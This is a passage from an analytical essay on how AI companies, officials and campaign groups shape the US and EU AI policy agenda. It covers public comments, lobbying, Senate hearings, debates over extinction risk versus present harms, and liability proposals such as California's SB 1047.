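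Technology companies wrote mostly about American leadership, national security, infrastructure and innovation. Many wanted a federal law to override state AI laws, and Google asked that developers not be held responsible for misuse by their customers. Campaign groups and academics wrote more about discrimination, civil liberties and ways for people to challenge decisions made by AI systems. Carvão and colleagues found that industry rarely mentioned discrimination or equity.

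The companies disagreed on some issues. Anthropic was unusual in stressing safety, and said the government should require tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. It also wanted limits on exporting the weights of certain models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Meta objected that export controls on open models would help China. Such disagreements can help put a question on the agenda, because officials hear about it from both sides. No large company had an obvious reason to bring up discrimination, so officials had to hear about it from someone else.

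The "civil society" label is misleading because Gemini was instructed to apply it to every trade association and to large companies such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. The US Chamber of Commerce therefore counts as civil society in the automated results, although Carvão and colleagues discuss trade associations separately in their close reading.

But individuals far outnumber the misplaced businesses. In 2025 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted comments from 755 organisations of all kinds. Subtracting the 265 comments from technology companies leaves at most about 490 organisations among the 9,318 civil-society comments. The automated results for "civil society" therefore mainly reflect private citizens and are a poor guide to how campaign groups differ from business groups.

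The model also discarded a comment that began "AI has no place in the future of America" because it offered nothing officials could act on. Discarding it makes sense for a study of policy proposals, but the comment would be useful in a study of the agenda because the writer clearly had a view on which question the government should be asking.

The roughly 10,000 comments on the American AI plan can't be read as an opinion poll. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares government consultations on AI in three countries, found that who responded depended on how each government advertised and designed its consultation, as well as on what worried the public. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 23.7% and non-profits 14.3%. By the IAPP's count, individuals sent more than 9,000 of the American comments.

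### Who was influencing whom

*America crafts an AI action plan*, a March 2025 Platformer newsletter column, counts how often the word "safety" appears in the largest AI companies' submissions. The word appeared just once in those from OpenAI and Google, which ran to more than a dozen pages each, and not at all in Meta's. Anthropic used it only to refer to the government's AI Safety Institute.

The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. This matters little for the count, which anyone can repeat and which isn't especially flattering to Anthropic, but it matters more for his interpretation. He thinks Anthropic disguised its safety concerns as national security concerns, which is a kinder explanation than that the company had lost interest. Anthropic's submission gives his view some support, because it discusses whether AI models will answer questions about biological weapons,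 which a count of one word misses.

The companies also knew what their readers wanted. A month earlier, Vice President J.D. Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the White House had said that the plan would prevent burdensome requirements on business. The missing word may therefore be better evidence that the government influenced the companies than that the companies influenced the government, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions would suggest.

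The White House published the plan in July 2025, and the IAPP compared it with what the 755 organisations had requested. The plan covers data centres, energy, workforce training and cooperation between government and business, which were all popular requests. It omits three other popular requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Officials evidently had priorities of their own too, since the plan gives a prominent place to "woke AI", which only a few organisations had mentioned.

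Copyright is the most interesting omission from the plan. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about it. OpenAI and Meta had raised it too, because they wanted the government to declare that they could legally train models on copyrighted work. More than 400 people from the film industry signed a submission opposing them. So neither public demand nor company demand guaranteed a question a place in the plan.

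Leaving copyright out of the plan favors companies that already train on copyrighted work, because they can continue while the courts decide, whereas artists who want to be paid need someone to act. In the speech that launched the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement shouldn't go so far that it holds back innovation. So the administration had a view on the question but left it out of the document.

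### Who supplies the evidence

Companies might also get their way by sending officials large amounts of technical material that nobody else has the time or knowledge to check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in public comments to US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After removing short comments, form letters and unreadable files, they used AI models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

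Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, civil-society organisations cited 2.32 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.40 times as many and trade associations 1.67 times as many. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and websites were the most common source. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses.

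About half of the comments from businesses referred to the organisation's own work, a share that wasn't reliably different from those of other groups. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, and they included universities and civil-society organisations as well as businesses and trade associations.

These results count against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with evidence, but they don't measure which topics the comments raised. Suppose an agency asks how to make medical chatbots more accurate. A university sends thirty pages on testing methods with eighty references, and the company in the painkiller case sends a two-page letter with three. The university supplies far more evidence, but neither mentions compensation. A patients' group might raise it in one sentence with no references, and would rank last by number of citations.

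The agency also chooses the subject before anyone comments on it. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the period before officials draft a proposal may be the most important, because the framing they choose at that stage shapes the law. A company that has already convinced an agency to ask about accuracy needs to send only a short letter. It can also present its best evidence in a private meeting, where Tran and colleagues couldn't count it.

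It is unclear how much comments influence regulators. Tran and colleagues couldn't test this, because many of the 40 consultations haven't led to a regulation. They cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies mention comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

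Tran and colleagues describe civil-society organisations as "honest brokers", who keep a range of options open by citing many kinds of sources. This description is generous, because they didn't examine what the citations were for, and a campaign group can cite fifty papers that all support the same conclusion.

### Whom senators hear from

Legislators choose the witnesses for their hearings, so the choice shows whose advice they want. Almost all of the federal documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied included calls for public participation, but most of the specific recommendations were to involve experts from industry or government. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined what legislators and witnesses said to each other in 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

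Leach identified three ideas that executives put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies need to lead it in keeping with American values. Each can rule out a question. If AI's development is inevitable, for example, nobody needs to discuss slowing it down. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

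The best evidence that senators picked up ideas from executives concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

Other examples are weaker evidence of influence because the senators spoke before the executives. Leach argues that senators adopted the idea of inevitability, quoting William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who said much the same thing. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised concerns about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, well before Rijul Gupta, the head of a company called Deep Media, warned against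 copying China's approach to regulation at the fifth. Senators and executives may both have picked up these ideas from the news.

Industry was also less dominant than Leach suggests. The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten out of sixteen, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix labels only eight of them purely as technology industry representatives. Three more have mixed labels that include the industry: the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google. Counting all three as industry gives 11 of the 21, just over half, although Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

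The rest were mostly academics, media executives, former technology employees and a state election official. None of the 21 was listed as someone an AI product had hurt. A larger share of academics would not have changed that. The absence of such people may have affected the agenda more than the exact number of executives did.

### Lobbying and election money

Lobbyists do most of their work out of public view, but some figures exist. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them. Of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, 77% were with industry.

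These figures are from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and they show who got access rather than what they asked for. They also don't show whether lobbying or official attention came first. Companies hire lobbyists when legislators start to write bills, so a surge in lobbying can be a response to the agenda as well as an attempt to change it. Researchers can begin to separate the two by tracking lobbying and official attention over time.

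Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI are much less supportive when they lobby in private. If so, researchers who study only submissions and testimony will underestimate the opposition to regulation. A company can also let a trade association object on its behalf. One expert considered the appearance of industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it.

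Some technology lobbyists are former government officials. Cédric O, a former French minister with a reputation for criticising the technology industry, joined Mistral and then pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how much such moves matter in AI policy. Companies also help pay for technical staff in Congress, as Open Philanthropy does through the Horizon fellowships. One expert thought technical staff make Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation, which could mean they protect the industry or spot unworkable ideas.

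Companies also try to reach officials through voters. The trade association TechNet launched a $25 million advertising campaign about beneficial uses of AI. None of the experts could say how well such campaigns work.

Election spending is a more direct method. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". According to one of the experts, many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. In 2025, before the 2026 midterm elections, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues put the pledges at tens of millions of dollars.

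Money like this can affect the agenda even if no one spends it. A legislator considering a bill to compensate injured chatbot users might think about the attack ads the money could buy and work on something else instead. This would be a non-decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, and a researcher who counted bills and hearings would miss it.

However, the same legislator could have dropped the bill because voters weren't interested or because the committee chair disliked it. Donors also tend to support candidates who already agree with them, so a Congress full of candidates they backed doesn't prove that the donations changed anyone's mind. To learn more, researchers would have to ask legislators and their aides which bills they had considered and abandoned, and why.

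Heavy spending can also backfire. Schattschneider thought that the losing side in a private conflict has every reason to bring in the public. A candidate whom AI investors are spending millions to defeat can easily do that by talking about AI, even if the attack ads don't mention it.

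## Which risks companies stress, and whether warnings of catastrophe displace other harms

AI companies have changed the risks they stress several times in a decade. In the late 2010s they mostly talked about fairness and privacy. In 2023 several of their leaders warned of human extinction. In 2025 they wrote to the White House about China, and in 2026 some of them asked governments to help slow down their own work. Critics suspect that talk of extinction keeps present harms off the agenda, and that this suits the companies.

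### Ethics principles and the missing red lines

Companies rushed to publish ethical principles for AI after a run of scandals. In 2018, for example, journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles from companies, governments and others, which shows a rise from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Most of the sets covered fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency. Some companies also set up ethics boards, but these couldn't veto projects.

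Critics called this *ethics washing*, using the language of ethics to escape scrutiny and avoid regulation. Green cites a study of Silicon Valley in which people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would hold off the government. In slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to postpone, avoid or replace regulation.

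Metzinger thought he had just seen this happen on an expert group that the European Commission had appointed to write ethics guidelines for AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and industry held half the seats once lobbying associations were counted. Only four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed prohibiting several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated identification by facial recognition.

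Metzinger says that industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version, from April 2019, refers to "concerns" and "tensions" that people should weigh. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also blamed industry, particularly the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. This account comes from members who lost the argument. Industry also wasn't united, since one of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company.

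The guidelines also lost a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become independent of people. This time the pressure came from academics, as the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote survived. Metzinger later complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Companies did not defend the section, as they might have if they had already seen talk of catastrophe as a useful distraction.

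The guidelines did take time away from discussion of the law. The group was also supposed to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, and Pachl wanted that debate to cover who is liable when a product involving several companies goes wrong. Klöver and Fanta report that this discussion stopped in November 2018 because of fears that the guidelines would be late. It later resumed, and by June 2019 the group was calling for a ban on some uses, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). The ethics debate may have delayed binding rules, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 did prohibit certain kinds of social scoring.

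### From extinction to China

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and others in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which compared the risk from AI to "pandemics and nuclear war". Green notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had already created OpenAI in 2015 to reduce an "existential threat" from AI. That was seven years before ChatGPT, when there was little for regulators to oversee.

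Executives at other companies disagreed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on existential threats. So people inside the industry, as well as its critics, complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This complaint could also serve a company's interests. Meta let outsiders download its models, which strict rules against catastrophic misuse might have made difficult.

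Some of the industry opposed regulation of both catastrophic risks and other harms. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes lobbying by IBM, Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had named both "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as enemies. Transformer's main funder worries about catastrophe, but the lobbying it describes is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies in general want the public to fear AI.

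Companies that warned of catastrophe, or supported research on it, didn't necessarily want laws to address it. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required basic documentation and review from only the largest companies, and only for very advanced models. The AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms, points out that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill, though leading companies had been happy to work with the federal government's new AI Safety Institute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

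By early 2025 most of the largest companies hardly used the word "safety" in their submissions to the White House and wrote about American leadership instead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by dropping safety rules and winning the AI race. Abiri attributes this belief to policymakers in many countries, so the companies may have been repeating what officials already thought. Companies can also use the race, unlike a warning of extinction, to argue against almost any rule.

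### When staff raise a risk

Employees have sometimes drawn attention to risks that their employers preferred to discuss differently or not at all. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team when they helped write a paper on the limitations and harms of large language models, which are central to Google's business. Google tried to make the authors retract it and, according to Green, fired both women, though Google said Gebru had resigned. Journalists then discovered that Google had been telling researchers who wrote about sensitive topics to "strike a positive tone".

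Other employees have raised concerns about catastrophic risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster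 if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The Anthropic and Google cases don't establish that companies in general tolerate talk of extinction and punish talk of present harms. Anthropic's leaders often discuss catastrophe themselves, whereas the paper by Gebru and Mitchell's team criticised a product that Google wanted to sell. But the cases are about six years apart, and the OpenAI complaint suggests that warnings about safety aren't always welcome either. Coxon also did more than repeat his employer's message. In Entman's terms, he defined the same problem but named two companies as its cause, whereas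 a chief executive who says that humanity faces a dangerous technology blames nobody in particular.

### The displacement argument

The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that people should "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Many critics of the industry have said something similar. Their argument has roughly four steps:

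1. The public, the press and governments can pay attention to only a limited number of questions about AI.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take up much of that attention.
3. Companies benefit from this, because rules about future systems cost them less than rules about the products they sell today.
4. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

Suppose a television programme has ten minutes for AI. The producer can invite a scientist who fears extinction or the patient from the painkiller case, who ended up in hospital because of the chatbot. The scientist is more dramatic. The company in that case would also much prefer the scientist, because it won't be asked to pay for a harm that hasn't happened.

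The third step supplies a motive, but the argument can hold without it, because a scientist with no ties to any company would take up the same ten minutes. The third step also isn't always true. A ban on training larger models could cost a leading AI company far more than compensating some patients.

The argument assumes that attention to catastrophe would otherwise go to present harms, though its supporters often don't say so. The ten minutes might otherwise have gone to a story about a new phone. Warnings of extinction might also persuade the programme to hire a reporter to cover AI, who would then have time to find the patient. The second step looks doubtful, at least for the news, since existential risks got relatively little coverage in the 27-country study.

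### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

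Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how great its impact would be. As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares ratings of present harms between participants who saw those headlines and the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large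 if the headlines had no effect, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
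| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception, which counts against Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion, came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact. That result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, which was a reason to repeat the question, and the larger third experiment found a slight increase. A rough calculation from the third experiment's uncorrected result puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

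Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

This is good evidence against displacement in individual minds. But the reading was brief, and two years of such headlines might have a different effect. The rating scales also let participants avoid choosing between risks, since they could give every risk nine out of ten, which Gallup's question about the most important problem doesn't allow. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably careful conclusion that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically"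 at the expense of present ones.

Institutions can address fewer risks than a person can worry about. If a Senate subcommittee with two hours for a hearing on AI invites three experts on biological weapons, it won't have time to hear from a patient about medical advice from chatbots, even though every senator on it might be as worried about that advice as before. A regulator with six technical staff faces a similar choice, as does Congress if, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared, it passes only one law on AI. An experiment with headlines can't test this, because the limit is on time and staff rather than on how much people can worry about.

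### How safety work could displace binding rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how other harms can lose institutional attention even if people remain just as concerned about them. They focus more on technical safety work, such as testing and alignment, than on warnings of extinction, and argue that this work can steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards.

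Yew and Judge start from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about software for sharing music files. Wu distinguished two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. It can design its product so that the law is hard to apply, or it can try to change the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use safety techniques to change the law as well. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn.

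When an AI company promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the promise is worth little unless the tests are good, so the company describes them as rigorous. When legislators propose binding rules, the company replies that the science of testing is still young. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI's 2023 comments to the US government had also stressed how new the science was. The obvious response is to improve the tests. Companies help pay for that research and cooperate with government institutes that do it. This makes both the tests and the voluntary promises more respectable, while a binding law can go on seeming premature for years.

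In the painkiller case, a regulator might ask whether the model had passed its safety tests, and the company could truthfully say yes. But those tests might concern chemical weapons and cyberattacks. What the company owes the patient wouldn't come up, even though nobody had argued against discussing it. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, similarly worried that the word "safety" can make harmful systems look respectable.

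Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail or that the companies are lying. A company can also say, without contradicting itself, that a test is rigorous by today's standards and still too new to write into law. The larger problem is that the paper shows what companies said but not what legislators would have done otherwise. In one of its better examples, Google asked in 2021 for open-source software to fall outside the EU's AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. But small developers and universities had their own reasons to want that exemption. Another example is a document that carelessly repeated the claim that one of Anthropic's alignment methods "ensures" that a model follows its rules, but it came from the European Parliament's archive unit, which doesn't regulate AI.

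### A reply to the displacement argument

Swoboda and colleagues published their reply to the displacement argument before *Anti-Regulatory AI* appeared, so they answer the older version, that talk of extinction displaces other harms. They list four effects that critics attribute to such talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and legislators doing the same. For each, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it distracts from present harms.

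The best argument against crediting fear of extinction for the AI industry's funding and influence is that other causes explain them better. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have a lot of say in AI policy, but executives also had a lot of say in tobacco and energy policy while playing risks down, so money and existing power are a more likely reason for their influence.

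Swoboda and colleagues give examples of companies and policymakers responding to present harms. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same year he vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, even though it came out a few months after the extinction statement.

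These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also give little evidence about which present harms were missing. A law against deepfakes mostly targets the people who make or spread them, so a company can support it without accepting any obligation to its own users.

Swoboda and colleagues admit there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a government that cared only about catastrophe might not require it. They also accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, though they blame the profit motive, not talk of extinction. Yew and Judge say something similar. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns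 on existential risk, but the argument relies on public events that readers can check.

Together, the two papers make voluntary standards a more plausible cause of displacement than frightening predictions. Predictions take up time at a hearing, while a voluntary standard gives legislators a reason to think that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026 several AI leaders began to say that the industry was moving too fast. In January Amodei published a 20,000-word essay about AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found its remedies more valuable than its warnings. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an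 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out the weekend after Coxon resigned. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Amodei argued for slower development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation, and both Altman and Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei set out more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposed a general pause.

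David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had been arguing with the companies since September. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for Washington (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026) and said that ordinary product liability should discipline them (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

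The companies' calls can be read in at least three ways. Their leaders may mean what they say. They may be advertising, since saying a product is powerful enough to end the world makes it sound worth buying. Or they may want to write the rules before somebody else does.

Hubinger's comments suggest that the warnings are sincere, since a marketing department would be unlikely to announce that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Coxon's resignation is evidence that at least some employees believed the danger was real, because he gave up his career over it. But researchers' beliefs don't explain why a chief executive publishes an essay on a particular weekend.

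In support of the marketing reading, Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is still willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. Quartz had already called the January essay "a positioning statement". The weakness of this reading is that almost anything a company says before a share sale might impress investors, and a law letting the government block its training runs might well put them off.

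Sacks's charge of capture is more specific. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That could happen without any change in the law, because computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size costs $40 million and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $10 million after four years. More start-ups could then cross the threshold and have to employ people to comply with the bill.

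However, as Lawfare notes, Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should be lighter for smaller companies. Raising the threshold over time would solve much of the problem. Sacks has his own interests, since venture capitalists invest in start-ups. A bill that hasn't passed can't be capture as Wei and colleagues define it, so the charge is still a prediction.

Challenging a company to slow down alone doesn't test its sincerity either, because a sincere company might refuse just as one seeking publicity would. Coxon gave the reason, which is that its researchers expect a less careful rival to overtake them. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back may also face antitrust problems. A better test would be whether a company will commit to stop at a stated level of capability if named competitors do the same, and let outsiders check. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down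 should be glad to sign such a commitment, whereas one that only wants attention would have reason to avoid it.

Negotiations over the bill could show whether a company's support comes from fear of catastrophe or from self-interest. Suppose legislators offer to raise the threshold so that the bill never covers start-ups, and in return ask for a stronger power to block training at the largest companies. A company that fears catastrophe should accept, because start-ups aren't building the most dangerous models, while a company that wants protection from competitors should resist both changes. Researchers would need to see the drafts and emails that lobbyists send to congressional staff as well as the companies' public essays, because private lobbying may not match public support.

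The timing of executives' warnings could help show whether they are marketing. Warnings meant as advertising should cluster around product launches and share sales, while sincere ones should follow worrying test results and accidents. The September essay fits both patterns, because it appeared days after Coxon's resignation and during preparations for a share sale. One essay can't settle the question, but a researcher could compare the dates of several years of warnings with both kinds of event, including accidents that the companies didn't announce at the time.

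## How legal liability for AI harm enters and leaves the agenda

Someone already injured by a chatbot needs liability law, because a law that slows AI development does not help them. AI companies have an obvious reason to want liability law weak. Since 2022, lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington have all proposed liability rules for AI, and several of the largest companies responded in publicly available letters.

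A liability proposal can fail in three ways. Lawmakers may never consider it, which is a non-decision if somebody used power to keep it from them. They may consider it and reject it. Or they may adopt something milder, such as a duty to publish safety plans, and stop discussing compensation. The patient in the painkiller case gets nothing under any of the three, but the evidence of company influence would be in a different place for each. A researcher who suspects a non-decision has to look for proposals that nobody drafted. If lawmakers rejected a bill, there should be a record of the lobbying against it, and if they adopted a substitute, somebody negotiated it.

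### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

Under a late version of *SB 1047*, if a violation led to death, injury or property damage, the state's Attorney General could sue for damages and a penalty. The penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the first penalty would be at most $10 million. That is much less than the damage from a $500 million disaster, so most of the financial threat came from the damages. The bill also voided contracts in which customers gave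 up claims under it.

The bill would have done little for the painkiller patient. One overdose isn't a mass-casualty event, and the bill let the Attorney General, rather than injured people, sue for harm. The patient could still have sued under existing law, which the bill left alone.

Companies attacked the bill anyway. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Microsoft also opposed it. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this claim, which came from a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing.

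Meta objected to liability more directly, writing that the bill put "disproportionate obligations on model developers" because they might be held responsible for how someone else used their technology, as GovTech reported. Meta had more reason than most to worry about this because it made downloadable models. It also complained that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

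OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August that doesn't mention liability. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters that the federal government should handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the companies' real concern was that "liability is alien to tech". That may be true of OpenAI, but its stated argument is respectable, and we can't tell from the letter whether it had another motive.

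Anthropic (2024) took a different position in a letter of 23 July, refusing to support the bill as it stood and asking for long amendments. Most of these would have weakened the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic wanted to drop a planned agency, remove criminal penalties and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. But it also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if flaws in their safety plans had contributed to it. It argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop.

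A court would then have had to decide whether a company's plan was good enough. The late version of the bill required courts to consider how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, though this was only one factor and wasn't conclusive. If every company's plan were weak, each would look reasonable by comparison, so the companies would in effect have helped to write the standard for judging them.

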